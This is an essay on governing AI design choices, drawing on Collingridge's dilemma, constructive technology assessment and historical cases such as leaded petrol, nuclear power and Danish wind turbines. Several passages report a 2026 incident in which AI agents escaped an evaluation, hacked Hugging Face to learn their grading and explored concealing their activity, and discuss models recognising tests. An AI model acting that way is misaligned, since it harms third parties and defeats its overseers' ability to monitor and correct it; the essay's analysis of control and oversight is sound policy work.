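Self-driving cars are the best example in *AI as Normal Technology* of markets and regulators correcting a technology as companies deploy it. Waymo deployed its cars cautiously and had the best safety results of the four companies the paper discusses. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and fell behind. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which was notoriously lax about safety. Regulators watched, set standards and could withdraw permission to operate, without needing to choose the right design for a self-driving car beforehand.

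Correction worked because people could see a crash and tell whose car had caused it. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast this with social media, where researchers still dispute how much harm recommendation algorithms do and regulators have been slow to act. They say that liability, which makes companies pay for harm after the fact, suits AI better than trying to assess every risk in advance. But they add that uncertainty about causes limits liability and that fear of lawsuits may discourage useful work. The harm from leaded petrol was also hard to trace. It built up gradually, and a court could not have linked one child's lost mental ability to one company's fuel.

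Even a quick correction may leave the underlying design unchanged. After the Morris worm spread across the internet in 1988, the community set up a dedicated computer emergency response team (Azhar, 2026, *AI doesn't need a mind to run amok*). That was a sensible response, and supporters of resilience can fairly count it in their favor, but the insecure design stayed in place.

Recent AI incidents give some support to both sides. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents escaped an internal evaluation and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools, to find out how the evaluation was grading them. Investigators published an account within weeks, OpenAI later disclosed six more incidents, and nothing irreversible happened. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* (September 2026), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that known control methods would have prevented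 the attack and that companies should be liable for what their agents do.

However, slow adoption gave no protection here, because the agents did their damage during testing, before any customer had used them. The Indian Express' *How 'rogue' AI agents became a 'warning shot' about humans losing control* reports that some of them also explored ways to alter or conceal parts of their activity. Ordinary correction depends on people noticing errors, and a more capable system might hide its errors better.

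Learning from mistakes also requires surviving them. A car company can recall a bad model, and its victims can sue. After a permanent loss of control over AI, there might be no later version to improve and no court able to enforce a judgment. Past recoveries are weak evidence about such a case, because a society that had failed to recover would not be here to study its past. Supporters of waiting therefore need a separate reason to think that the first serious errors will be small. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that organisations require a system to succeed at minor tasks before they trust it with important ones. This would catch a clumsy system, but it is less reassuring about one that behaves well in tests because it can recognise them.

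### Restrictions that outlast their reasons

Supporters of waiting also point out that an early intervention can become entrenched. Thierer (2022), in *Governing Emerging Technology*, writes of the "near-permanence of regulation". Narayanan and Kapoor make the milder claim that regulation tends to create categories and may "prematurely freeze" products and ways of working that are still changing. For instance, a law might distinguish only between fully automated decisions and decisions that a person approves. A company that invented a better form of oversight, in which a person reviews only the doubtful cases, might then face the same burdens as a company with no oversight.

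The same thing could happen with a rule about AI designs. A regulator who wanted in 2016 to require the design that was easiest to align would have chosen among the systems of the time, before anyone knew that language models would write out their reasoning in ordinary words. The rule might have delayed this written reasoning, which many safety researchers now want to keep more than any other feature.

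But restrictions don't always last. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (May 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan describe how the US government restricted exports of encryption software in the 1990s and even opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Court rulings and executive action eventually undid the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking. But the surveillance powers the government acquired in response to dynamite terrorism kept growing. Thierer himself, in *Colorado's AI Law Is a Cautionary Tale for the Nation* in Reason, describes lawmakers scrambling to fix a rushed law, which suggests the law was not very permanent.

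Once thousands of companies have built on a design, nobody can repeal it the way a legislature can repeal a law, though legislatures rarely do so. The argument for waiting is also strongest against steering by legal mandate, because a funder who backs the wrong design can stop paying for it.

### What the two sides fear in each other

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, thinks critics are wrong to call AI safety advocates hostile to technology or afraid of all risk. In *We're Arguing About AI Safety Wrong*, Toner (2025) instead uses the contrast between *dynamism* (a preference for open-ended experiment and competition) and *stasis* (a preference for stability and control) from Virginia Postrel's 1998 book *The Future and Its Enemies*.

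Dynamists fear that safety measures will put a few people in charge of the technology. Toner gives examples that she thinks justify this fear, including the assumption that fewer leading AI projects would be safer, efforts to keep powerful AI in few hands, and the push in 2023 for licences to train the most advanced models. She also criticises the habit of working backwards from a single "theory of victory". This criticism applies to paradigm steering when its supporters treat one design as the goal for the whole field.

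Safety advocates fear that open competition will lead to a disaster that ends all further experiment. Toner takes this fear seriously and argues that a future in which AI systems made the decisions and people were dead or powerless wouldn't have the kind of dynamism worth wanting, however inventive its economy was. She would judge safety measures partly by whether they leave room for decentralised experiment afterwards.

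Steering can fall on either side of this distinction. A dynamist could support paying a team to build a rival to the transformer, since that adds a competitor, and Toner counts differential technology development among the promising options. The same dynamist could still object strongly to requiring every company to use the rival, since that would remove competitors.

### What would count against waiting

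Christiano said his priorities would change if there were very strong evidence that prosaic AI can't be aligned, which would strengthen the case for another approach or for coordination among developers, or if the problem were solved quickly, which would free researchers to work on something else. In his 2018 essay, Thierer names no outcome that would count against muddling through.

In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor made two testable predictions, that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The second is hard to test. For example, an AI that raised more money for charity than professional fundraisers would not refute it because, as they point out, people often give to charity willingly.

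They also treat the speed at which people adopt AI for consequential tasks as a key measure, because much faster adoption would leave regulators less time. But in a September 2025 guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they write that a new breakthrough shouldn't make anyone more sceptical of their view, because they expect slow effects even from rapid progress in AI capabilities. They concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, and that if they are wrong they will probably be wrong "wholesale". The AI Futures Project's *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts recursive self-improvement within two to ten years, and argues that the resulting systems would overcome the limits that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on.

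That concession gives policymakers a reason to support research on alternative designs. If a view is likely to be either right or completely wrong, it makes sense to insure against its being wrong, and such research is a fairly cheap way to do that.

Narayanan and Kapoor now describe control as harder than they once did. In the 2025 guide, they wrote that controlling AI without aligning it "doesn't even seem particularly hard" and needed no scientific breakthroughs. A year later, after the attack on Hugging Face, they wrote that control is not a solved problem, and that it will keep up with more capable agents only if people invest enough in new research, usable tools and changes inside AI companies. They remain cautiously optimistic, though in May 2026 they granted that restricting access to advanced systems might help in the short run. They have not adopted the case for steering, but they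 no longer write as if the remedy for the winning design mostly exists already, so waiting is now a good plan only if somebody pays to develop that remedy in the meantime.

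## Collingridge's own answer: choose what can be corrected

People who want to steer AI design early must judge correctly which design is safer, while those who want to wait must be right that they can still fix whichever design prevails. Collingridge assumed that people would often get such judgments wrong, so he asked for decisions whose errors they could find soon and repair cheaply, rather than for better forecasts of a technology's effects. Genus and Stirling found that writers on responsible innovation often cite his dilemma but seldom engage deeply with the rest of his argument.

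Collingridge started from the philosopher Karl Popper's view that nobody can prove a scientific theory true and that science advances by trying to refute its theories. He applied the same thinking to decisions, rejecting what he called the "justificationist" view that a decision is rational only if people can fully justify it beforehand. People can't fully justify a decision about a new technology, because they don't know all the possible outcomes, let alone how likely each one is. But they can choose in a way that lets them discover a mistake and recover from it. Collingridge called such a decision "corrigible". AI safety researchers now use that word for an AI that accepts correction, so "correctable" is less confusing.

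### Five tests of a decision

*Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) quotes Collingridge's definition. A decision is easy to correct if people can discover a mistake "quickly and cheaply" and the mistake imposes only small costs that they can remove quickly and at little expense. Five tests make this definition more precise.

The first is the *time to detect an error*. *Averting Catastrophe* (Morone and Woodhouse, 1988) describes a case where this was short. Farmers began to spray orchards with arsenic-based and similar pesticides in the 1870s, and beekeepers soon noticed that their bees were dying. Entomologists put netting over a tree with bees inside, sprayed it as usual, and found that most of the bees died. By the 1890s, advisers were telling farmers to spray after the blossom had gone, and they quickly did so. But with leaded petrol, detection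 took decades. Collingridge wanted people to keep looking for errors for as long as a technology is in use. He thought three things commonly get in the way: one side has most of the money for expertise, a few experts dominate the field, and secrecy rules protect important facts from criticism.

*Control cost* is the cost of applying a remedy once people know a decision was mistaken. For the orchardists it was a later spraying date, and for leaded petrol it included changes to refineries and engines.

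*Insensitivity to error* also depends on the harm done before the remedy takes effect. A choice is insensitive to error if people can find and fix a mistake quickly, and if choosing wrongly makes "little difference to the final pay-off". Suppose one option yields 100 if an assumption holds and 20 if it fails, while another yields 85 if it holds and 75 if it fails. Wrongly picking the first option loses 55 compared with the better choice, while wrongly picking the second loses only 15. Collingridge would favour the second, even though its best result is lower.

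People often don't know the control cost in advance, and when they don't, Collingridge advised preferring options with *low fixed cost*. For example, two power schemes might each cost £1 billion over their lifetimes, but one requires £800 million before it produces any electricity and the other £200 million. If the expected demand never appears, the owner of the first has lost four times as much.

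The last test is whether a decision keeps *options open*, so that nobody has to rely on a single technology. A system of many small units usually keeps more options open than one with a few large units that need specialised infrastructure, though it gives up some economies of scale.

None of these tests requires a forecast of what the technology will do to society. In 1982 Collingridge wrote that people can judge flexibility "from the system itself", without knowing how the system will interact with its surroundings. He hoped to get around the information problem this way.

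### Correcting errors and controlling direction

Genus and Stirling point out that Collingridge distinguished *correctable* decisions from *controllable* ones. A decision is correctable to the extent that people can easily put particular errors right, and controllable if the wider society can change the technology's direction effectively, in good time and at a bearable cost.

If a model reveals private data, an AI company might correct the error within weeks by retraining the model. But if the design itself makes such leaks likely, and every company has built its business on that design, the industry's direction may still be nearly impossible to change. A long record of successful repairs can therefore give a false impression of control.

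Collingridge was not consistent about this. In a passage that Croy quotes, he treats easy correction, easy control and open options as equivalent ways to view the same skill. He also uses "control costs" there for the upfront cost of making a decision correctable, rather than the cost of the remedy. Croy's main objection begins with that upfront cost.

### The hedging circle

Even people who try to be careful can make a technology harder to change. Collingridge called one way this happens the *hedging circle*, and his example was electricity.

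Planners feared a shortage, so they assumed that the economy and the demand for electricity would grow fast. Most of the supply came from large central power stations, so preparing for high demand meant building more of them. Consumers adjusted to the larger supply by using more electricity, and demand rose to meet the forecast. This made the forecast look sound and justified another round of building.

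The planners misjudged the consequences of being wrong because they considered only the risk of failing to meet their own generous forecast. Small local generators and energy efficiency looked risky because they might not deliver enough. If the planners had also counted the cost of building stations that nobody needed, the large stations would have looked risky as well.

Paradigm steering could create a similar circle. Suppose funders most fear having no alignable design ready in time, so they put most of their money into the most promising candidate. Researchers learn more about that design and build more tools for it, while the alternatives remain poorly understood. When the funders next compare designs, the one they favoured looks safest partly because their funding produced more evidence about it. They could avoid this by also paying people to look for faults in the favoured design and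 to test the alternatives on the same tasks.

### Four marks of an inflexible technology

Collingridge studied high-rise flats built from prefabricated parts, nuclear power, large irrigation schemes and the US space shuttle. He identified four features that make a technology hard to correct:

- *Long lead time.* People commit themselves years before they see results, so they rely on longer forecasts and learn of their errors later.
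- *Large unit size.* Each unit is a big share of the whole, so there are few chances to learn from one before building the next.
- *High capital cost.* Most of the money goes in before the technology does anything useful, so stopping saves little.
- *Dependence on special infrastructure.* Supporting equipment, such as a uranium enrichment plant, may have no other use, and its owners lose money if the technology goes.

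These features can make a technology cheaper to run when it works, but they make it slow and expensive to abandon if it turns out to be a mistake. Collingridge thought nuclear power had all four, and argued in 1983 that governments should stop developing the breeder reactor, an even less flexible type that makes new fuel as it runs. The largest AI systems have at least some of these features, since developers train them on specialised chips in very large data centres.

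The marks indicate how hard a technology is to leave, not how dangerous it is. *Social Control of Technological Risks* counts civilian nuclear power among the successes of risk management. The article puts the projected radiation deaths among the public from Three Mile Island and Fukushima at about zero. Chernobyl killed roughly 35 people soon after the accident and may eventually kill about 4,000 more through cancer, whereas pollution from American coal plants killed an estimated 13,200 people in 2010 alone. Engineers could build in several layers of protection, and regulators had only a few sites to watch.

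Nuclear power's good safety record weakens any argument that inflexible technologies are bound to be unsafe, but it doesn't answer Collingridge's main complaint, which was that mistakes in choosing nuclear power would be very expensive to reverse. The record suggests that if an AI design had to become entrenched, it would help if a few competent organisations ran it at sites that outsiders could inspect.

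### A binding standard and a funded fallback

In process-based training, reviewers supervise the steps of a task as well as its result. Suppose there is moderate evidence that this produces more alignable systems than the usual training on results. One response would be a binding standard requiring every developer of advanced AI to use it. Another would be a fund to keep a process-based design working as a fallback while the rest of the industry carried on as before. The fund would pay a team to train an up-to-date model each year, maintain the tools, serve some real users and practise moving a customer over from the dominant design.

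| Test | Binding standard | Funded fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Time to detect an error | Many users find faults, but no current rival remains for comparison | Researchers can compare two live designs, but the fallback has fewer users to find its faults |
| Control cost | Legislators change the rule, developers retrain their models, and someone revives a neglected rival | The fund stops paying |
| Insensitivity to error | The whole industry runs on a worse design until it changes back | The fund loses its budget |
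| Fixed cost | Every developer rebuilds its training at the outset | One team needs a smaller sum, which the fund can review each year |
| Options kept open | One design | Two designs |

The fallback does better on most of these tests. It does better on the first because it gives researchers a comparison. Robert Kehoe misjudged lead partly because he never had an unexposed group to compare with his workers. If every advanced AI system used the same training method, researchers would have the same problem. They might see that systems sometimes cheat, but not whether another method would have made them cheat less.

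The table covers what happens if process-based training turns out to be the mistake, but the dominant design might be the mistake instead. The industry would then have to switch to the fallback, which would still be expensive, though less so than starting from old research papers. If the fallback had fallen far behind in ability, companies might refuse to switch. And if the dominant design caused a disaster before anyone switched, the fallback would not have helped.

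Legislators could also make the standard easier to correct. They could let it expire after two years unless renewed, apply it first to systems that control dangerous equipment, or exempt a few laboratories for comparison. Collingridge's tests are matters of degree, and a standard with all three features might do better on them than a fallback that the fund neglects.

### Why he would not pick the safer-looking winner

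For Collingridge, the claim that one design is safer is a forecast like any other, though it may be a good one. But making the whole industry depend on that forecast is a decision that is hard to correct, and it is made when evidence is poorest. Collingridge thought people should avoid decisions they cannot take in small steps. Genus and Stirling conclude from this that governments should create and preserve alternatives rather than give a favoured technology lavish subsidies or tax breaks.

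A design that is easier to align can also be harder to correct, which a comparison based only on alignability would overlook. A process-based system might be easier to check than its rivals but depend on thousands of trained reviewers, specialised software and contracts that assume both. If researchers later found that it had learned to write steps that only looked sound, it would be expensive to replace. Another design might be slightly harder to check but run on ordinary chips behind an interface that let a customer replace the model in a day.

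Collingridge still favored some technologies over others. He wanted to end work on the breeder reactor, removing one option for the sake of flexibility. Applied to AI, his view supports some steering toward designs that people can replace, and gives no special standing to whichever design the market prefers. Stirling (2014), in *Towards Innovation Democracy*, notes that companies are as prone as governments to poor or self-serving foresight. He compares innovation to a branching path and thinks people argue too much about how fast to go and who is ahead, when they should also ask "which way?" and "who says?". If all the leading developers compete to improve one design, there may be as few alternatives as under a government mandate.

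### The price of being able to change course

Croy objects that correctability costs money and that nobody can tell early on how much to spend on it. In Collingridge's example, nobody in 1908 could have foreseen the effects of the car, but nobody could have estimated the cost of monitoring cars for air pollution either, because people had neither the idea nor the instruments. The errors might also have been too rare or trivial to justify the expense. Croy concludes that Collingridge needs some of the predictive ability he says people lack.

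He has a similar objection to keeping options open. Every decision closes some options and opens others, so it makes no sense to count them. People need *desirable* options, and they have to predict something to know which those are. For example, a fallback AI design is worth paying for only if there is reason to think it is more alignable than the dominant design, or at least likely to fail in different ways.

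Collingridge's defenders can reply that the tests are comparative. A funder who has no idea what it would cost to replace either of two designs in ten years can still see that only one needs a special factory. This comparison helps rank the options, but it doesn't show how much performance to give up for the more correctable one. That depends on how likely and how serious the errors are.

Croy's proposal is more modest than Collingridge's. When people know very little, he says, they should develop a varied set of options, including some that can be corrected, and then concentrate on the best as they learn more. He also thinks that complete ignorance is rare. By 1990 people could forecast the effects of an electric car far better than anyone in 1908 could forecast those of the car, because most of what mattered about the electric car was already familiar.

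Croy applied this idea to the AI of his day. Educational expert systems took over decisions such as assessing students' work, while decision support systems gave teachers an analysis and left the decision to them. Croy judged decision support more correctable, because teachers can adapt to unusual students and sometimes learn from a single case. He added that this ranking would hold only until computers matched people in judgement and learning. He wanted developers to pursue decision support as vigorously as expert systems.

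De Jong (2025), in *Ethics Readiness of Technology*, makes two further criticisms. To make a technology adaptable, designers need some idea of what might go wrong. And in practice, "flexibility" often amounts to a periodic review that changes little. Her example of a harm that flexible design can't fully deal with is a large quantum computer that breaks the encryption now in use. The danger comes from the machine's main capability, so adjusting it afterwards doesn't help much. Some dangers of very capable AI may be like this.

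### Technology, society and who decides

Johnston argued in 1984 that Collingridge treated technology as something outside society. Collingridge replied in 1985 that the story of technology "obviously involves its social and institutional aspects as well". Genus and Stirling find the reply somewhat defensive, but they also point out that governments and large firms tend to promote inflexible technologies behind closed doors, as Collingridge well knew. Johnston's criticism does count against Collingridge's claim that people can judge flexibility from the system itself. Whether a hospital can replace its AI model depends on its contracts and on what its staff have learned to rely on, as well as on the software, so judging flexibility this way works only if "the system" includes those things.

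Kiran (2012) objected to the simple division between an early stage, when people can change a technology, and a late stage, when they understand it. In his view, much of what a technology is for becomes clear in the middle, while designers and users are still working it out together. This is a fair criticism of the dilemma, but it matters less for Collingridge's answer, because people who make many small decisions and look for errors after each one are already working in the middle. Collingridge said much less about how designers and users should do this together, a question that became the main concern of constructive technology assessment.

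Genus and Stirling raise two problems of their own. One is that small steps may be too slow when a society needs large and urgent change, as with climate change. Small steps can add up to radical change, but they accept that this only partly resolves the problem. The same difficulty would arise if researchers showed that the dominant AI design could not be aligned. Companies would need to replace it quickly, and cautious adjustment wouldn't be enough. A working fallback would help, because people would already have taken many of the small steps.

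The other problem is who decides. Collingridge wanted the people whom a technology affects to have a say, and he thought that learning by trial and error required different interest groups to share power, each with a veto. But he didn't explain how to identify those groups in advance or how to give the weaker ones any real influence. Who decides matters because people disagree about what counts as an error. If an AI system cuts a company's costs and makes its decisions harder for customers to challenge, the company may see nothing to correct. Vetoes also make it harder to adopt a bad design, but once the industry has adopted one, a group that profits from it could use its veto to keep it.

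### When a single error could be catastrophic

For AI, the most serious objection to Collingridge's answer is that a low control cost is irrelevant if an error leaves nobody able to apply the remedy. This objection applies equally to people who want to wait.

Morone and Woodhouse studied how the United States had dealt with five risks that seemed unsuited to trial and error: toxic chemicals, nuclear power, genetic engineering, damage to the ozone layer and climate change. Both had worked for Charles Lindblom, the political scientist whose ideas about small, reversible policy steps also influenced Collingridge. They conclude that plain trial and error works well only under two conditions. The effects of errors must be mild enough to bear, and clear information about those effects must arrive fairly soon. Where either condition fails, people have to change the method. The two authors found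 five strategies in use:

- Protect against the worst outcomes before starting.
- Where the danger is uncertain, err on the side of caution.
- Test for the danger under controlled conditions instead of waiting for it to appear.
- Watch for small failures and learn from them.
- Study the most important uncertainties first, because nobody can study them all.

As people learn more, they tighten or relax the initial protections.

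Genetic engineering came closest to using the whole system. In the 1970s, scientists learned to splice DNA from one organism into another, and some feared that a modified bacterium would escape and start an epidemic. The National Institutes of Health prohibited six classes of experiment. For all others, it required physical containment to keep organisms inside the laboratory and biological containment to make any that escaped unlikely to survive and spread. Researchers then tested worst cases, concentrating on the bacterium that most laboratories used. The tests were reassuring, and thousands of experiments caused no known illness. In stages, the agency dropped all the prohibitions and most of the containment requirements.

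Nuclear regulators began with a similar strategy, but their rules became stricter. Morone and Woodhouse attribute the difference to the risks. Laboratories could contain a bacterium and test the worst case. As reactors grew, engineers could no longer be sure that a building would contain a meltdown. Deliberately melting down a reactor would have taught them little, because a meltdown can happen in many ways.

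So the method depends on whether people can contain the danger and test for it, and AI is worse than genetic engineering on both counts. Some AI models can recognise a test and so could behave differently during it, and in July 2026 OpenAI's agents found weaknesses in their container and got out of an internal evaluation. Bacteria don't recognise tests or search for ways out. But AI designs may differ a good deal in how easy they are to contain and test. A system that can only answer questions is easier to contain than an agent with internet access, and a system whose reasoning people can read may be easier to test. Someone who accepts Collingridge's approach therefore has a reason to prefer such designs early, even without knowing which will be safest overall, because they make later errors easier to survive and notice.

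The historical record is encouraging but limited. Morone and Woodhouse asked why the United States had avoided catastrophe, and they concede that luck was part of the answer and that some of the harm might not have appeared yet. Their system also needs someone to act on the warnings. When they wrote, scientists had been studying the greenhouse effect for years, but no government had done more than fund research. People also have to imagine a worst case before they can protect against it. This brings back part of the information problem, although listing some intolerable outcomes takes less knowledge than predicting what will happen.

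Their book also describes a method close to the funded fallback. During the Second World War, the Manhattan Project needed enriched uranium for an atomic bomb, and nobody knew which way of producing it would work. Trying the methods one after another would have taken too long, so the project pursued several at once. The US government later did the same when it developed nuclear submarines and power reactors. This saves time when an approach fails, but it offers no protection if the failure is a disaster. An AI fallback has the same limitation. To make trial and error cautious, developers would also have to restrict what the dominant design may do, for instance by keeping it away from its own training process and from critical infrastructure. They would have to keep each restriction until the design had passed tests that could have revealed a serious problem.

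## Constructive technology assessment: changing the design while it is being made

Collingridge advised people to choose designs they could correct later. Supporters of *constructive technology assessment* (CTA) want users, critics and regulators to join in the design work, so that everyone learns about a technology's effects while developers can still change it. Design then becomes a series of decisions, each informed by what people learned from the previous version, instead of one big decision made in ignorance.

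*Towards New Forms of Participatory Technology Development* (Schot, 2001) traces constructive technology assessment (CTA) to the Netherlands. Technology assessment had mostly meant experts forecasting the impacts of existing designs. In 1984 the Dutch government asked for assessment that would feed into decisions while people were making them, and in 1986 it set up an organisation to do this, later renamed the Rathenau Institute. CTA grew out of that organisation's early work and out of research on the history, sociology and economics of technology.

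Supporters of constructive technology assessment object to a division of labour in which some people promote a technology and others deal with its effects afterwards. Schot and Rip (1997), in *The past and future of constructive technology assessment*, argue that societies should soften this division. The division helps explain why the Collingridge dilemma is so hard to escape, because responsibility for a design's effects falls to people who first see it when it is finished, not to those who could easily have changed it.

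CTA also assumes that the information problem arises partly because users find uses that designers didn't foresee. Early telephone companies sold the telephone as a practical tool for business and the household. They tried to discourage customers from chatting on it, and took some time to notice that chatting was a market. No laboratory study of the telephone would have revealed this, because customers came up with the use themselves. If many effects arise this way, better forecasting can't replace letting people use early versions and redesigning in response.

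A Dutch project on meat substitutes in the 1990s is one example. Representatives of companies, universities, supermarkets, ministries, and consumer and environmental groups met three times to agree on what a good substitute would need. Their discussions showed that developers had paid too little attention to taste and texture, and the developers redirected their research. Several companies and universities then started new research programmes. Schot calls this *first-order learning*, which means finding out what people want and connecting it to the design. The participants did not reach *second-order learning*, in which people question what they want, because they aimed for consensus and didn't discuss the values behind what people eat.

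Schot and Rip describe three general strategies for CTA: technology forcing, strategic niche management, and creating places where promoters and critics can adjust to one another.

### Technology forcing

*Technology forcing* means requiring a result that existing technology can't deliver and leaving industry to find a way. The best-known example is the US Clean Air Act of 1970, which, according to Equitable Growth (2016), set emission standards for which no technology existed. Cars had to cut emissions of carbon monoxide, nitrogen oxides and hydrocarbons by 90%. Lee Iacocca of Ford warned that the bill "could prevent continued production of automobiles" (quoted in Cry Wolf Project, *Clean Air Act of 1970*).

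A rudimentary catalytic converter already existed, however. According to Live Science's *California declared war on smog in the 1970s*, an inventor named Houdry had built one by the late 1950s. Carmakers then spent years in what the government called a conspiracy to keep emission controls off the market, and worked seriously on the converter only after the Act passed. So the law mainly made companies finish something they had good commercial reasons to leave alone.

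General Motors introduced its catalytic converter in 1974. EBSCO's *Automakers Introduce the Catalytic Converter* reports that it cut emissions by up to 96% for carbon monoxide and 76% for nitrogen oxides. MECA's *Regulatory Background on the U.S. Mobile Source Emission Control Program* describes how both Congress and the administration delayed the schedule. In 1977 Congress reset the deadlines to model years 1980 to 1983 and slightly relaxed the nitrogen oxide standard.

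Schot writes that catalytic converters "have barely made a dent" in pollution. Environmental Protection's *Converting the masses* (1999) partly supports him. It reports that cars were 97% cleaner than in 1970, but that the average American was driving twice as far, and that traffic and large vehicles had offset much of the gain. The extra driving can't explain much of that offset, since twice the distance at 3% of the pollution leaves only 6% of the original amount. Schot's verdict looks too harsh for the pollutants that the law covered.

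His argument is stronger for the pollutants that the law left out. A converter turns carbon monoxide into carbon dioxide, which the 1970 standards didn't limit, and it produces some nitrous oxide, a much stronger greenhouse gas. Johnson's *Regulating and Re-regulating the Automobile* describes how carmakers, besides fitting devices to the exhaust, began to reconsider combustion itself. But they kept the petrol engine because improving it was easier than replacing it.

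This case is evidence against the most pessimistic version of the power problem. By 1970 the car was about as entrenched as a technology can be, but legislators still changed it a great deal. They could do so because they knew which harm they wanted to reduce and could measure it at the exhaust pipe.

### Protected niches and the Danish wind turbine

In *strategic niche management*, a government or other sponsor shields a promising design from full competition for a while, in a limited market or place. Users try it, developers improve it, and the sponsor withdraws the protection once the design can compete. Danish wind power is the most instructive energy case, although nobody ran it as a CTA exercise. Schot warns that developing wind energy isn't in itself CTA.

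After the oil embargo of the 1970s, the United States and Denmark both pursued wind power. The US government spent about $486 million on wind research between 1974 and 1992 and set aside three-quarters of it for contractors developing large turbines. Garud and Karnøe (2003), in *Bricolage versus breakthrough*, report that neither the large-turbine nor the small-turbine programme in the US produced a viable technology. In Denmark, small firms and local cooperatives put up modest turbines and improved them as they went, and buyers received state subsidies. Garud and Karnøe call the American approach *breakthrough* and the Danish approach *bricolage*, in which many kinds of people make small contributions using what they have at hand.

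Sovacool (2012) reports that between 1975 and 1988 the US government spent twenty times as much on wind research as Denmark, yet by 1990 Danish manufacturers had supplied 45% of the world's turbine capacity. General Electric, the largest American manufacturer, later bought a patent from a German company instead of using an American design.

This contrast is partly misleading. The United States had more than forty times Denmark's population, so Denmark spent more per head. The research figures also leave out subsidies to buyers, which gave Danish firms customers to learn from. The American programme also built larger turbines, which are harder to build and give engineers fewer units to learn from, so it might have failed even with a more gradual approach. Kulkarni also argues that Garud and Karnøe left out other aspects of how the technology developed in the two countries.

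Karnøe (2012), in *How disruptive is wind power?*, reports that in the 1980s the arrangements for large turbines worked out poorly compared with those for small ones in Denmark too. This makes national differences a less likely explanation, but it still doesn't show whether the advantage came from taking small steps or from building small machines.

Tinkering may also matter mostly at the start. Hudson (2017), in *(Wind) Power to the People*, summarises a reply by Hendry and Harborne, who argue that beyond a certain point the industry needed science and large budgets. If they are right, the Danish case supports starting with many cheap experiments and spending heavily on the ones that work, but it doesn't show that small steps are enough throughout. A badly designed turbine also does limited damage when it fails, so its makers could learn from failures in the field.

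### Scenario workshops

The third and gentlest strategy uses *scenario workshops*, where developers, users, regulators and critics work through stories about how a technology might develop. Each group sees how the others would respond to its plans before committing to them.

te Kulve and Rip (2011), in *Constructing Productive Engagement*, prepared such a workshop on nanotechnology in food packaging, where microscopic particles can, for example, make plastic a better barrier. They found a "waiting game". Companies were waiting for clear rules before they invested, and regulators were waiting for products before they wrote the rules. One scenario let the stalemate continue until researchers drifted to other work. In another, regulators moved first, which reassured the large companies but burdened small ones. In the third, researchers and companies persuaded some critical campaign groups to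 join a shared platform by offering them a chance to influence the technology.

The participants met in early 2009. The only results te Kulve and Rip report are from evaluations of workshops of this kind, which had found "some broadening and use of new insights".

*Intervening in emerging nanotechnologies* (van Merkerk, 2007) describes a related Dutch project on lab-on-a-chip technology, which shrinks laboratory tests onto a small device. Van Merkerk interviewed people in and around the field to draw up 54 individual scenarios, then held workshops in four formats. At one, in Utrecht in February 2006, participants voted on what to discuss, typed in more than fifty possible applications, and scored their favourites for feasibility and desirability.

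Two months later, 85% of participants said their scenario had changed, at least in its details. Three-quarters said they now took more people or considerations into account in their work, and about half had changed their attitude to collaboration. But almost nobody had started anything new, and no new activity linked the technology's developers with outsiders. One scientist explained that his projects were already running and he could make changes only when new ones began.

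These figures are participants' own accounts, and people may be generous about a workshop they spent a day on. Even if the accounts are accurate, they show much more learning than steering. *Tailoring CTA for emerging technologies*, an article on the same method, presents early scenarios as a way to "bypass the Collingridge dilemma". The workshops may have eased the information problem for participants, but they did little about the power problem.

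### Counterparts for AI

Schot, Rip and their colleagues were not writing about AI, so the counterparts below are analogies and not their proposals.

Technology forcing for AI would set a performance requirement that developers could meet with any design. A regulator could plant opportunities to cheat in a set of tasks and require the developer's monitoring to catch at least 99% of the cheating. The rule would also have to limit false alarms, because otherwise a monitor that flagged everything would pass. Developers might comply by using a readable chain of thought or tools that decode latent reasoning. Checking compliance needn't take many tests. If the monitoring catches all of 299 independent cases of cheating, the regulator can be 95% confident that the true rate is at least 99%, since 0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.05.

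That confidence applies only to the kind of cheating in the test. Volkswagen exploited the same gap by programming diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and run more cleanly during it, as US regulators found in 2015. Volkswagen's engineers did this on purpose, but an AI system might learn to do it without its developer's knowledge.

A performance requirement suits people who want more alignable AI but don't trust themselves to pick the design. Judging by the catalytic converter, developers would most likely respond by adding a better monitor to the dominant design. That would be a good result if the dominant design can be made safe, but otherwise it would give false reassurance.

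No major jurisdiction appears to have set such a requirement by late 2026. The European Union's AI Act comes closest among the better-known laws. It will require developers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, but it sets no minimum rate at which the overseers must catch faults.

A protected niche for AI would be a market in which an alternative design has users before it can compete on ability. A group of public hospitals, for example, could sign a five-year contract for a system trained by step-by-step supervision, accept that it will be somewhat less capable, and report every case in which its reasoning misled a doctor. This goes further than paying a team to maintain a working fallback, because the doctors would help to change the design. Developers might learn from them that a chain of reasoning that satisfies a machine-learning researcher is useless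 on a busy ward, much as the meat-substitute developers learned about texture.

Part of this exists. LawZero is developing Scientist AI, and ARIA pays for verification tools. Both fund research, but neither is a protected market with regular customers.

In AI, the counterpart of the scenario workshop would be regular discussions between developers and outside critics before a company chooses the architecture and training method of its next model. Government institutes and independent evaluators already test leading models, but usually after those choices have been made. Researchers' discussions about industry norms for keeping models' reasoning readable are closer to this kind of exchange about design.

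AI companies may also be caught in a waiting game. Each might accept a small loss of performance to keep its models' reasoning readable if its rivals did the same, but none wants to go first. Regulators may hesitate to require readable reasoning when companies could abandon it next year. A workshop could at least show the companies whether they are all waiting for the same thing, though competition law and trade secrets would limit what they could share.

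### Who takes part and who can act

Critics of CTA complain that the participants are mostly insiders, and the evidence partly supports them. Participants in the Utrecht workshop gave the most votes to the question of what the real market would be in 2010 and none to the privacy of genetic information. The Dutch programme that included the meat-substitute project was supposed to involve users and citizens throughout, but they took no part in most of its projects. Schot explains that managers felt pressure to produce concrete technologies that would attract business funding.

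Inviting outsiders isn't enough, because some people argue better than others and organisers choose whom to invite. Te Kulve and Rip accept that dominant participants influence what others are willing to say, and that organisers must negotiate the content with their sponsors. They suggest that organisers include their own aims and strategies in the scenarios so that participants can challenge them.

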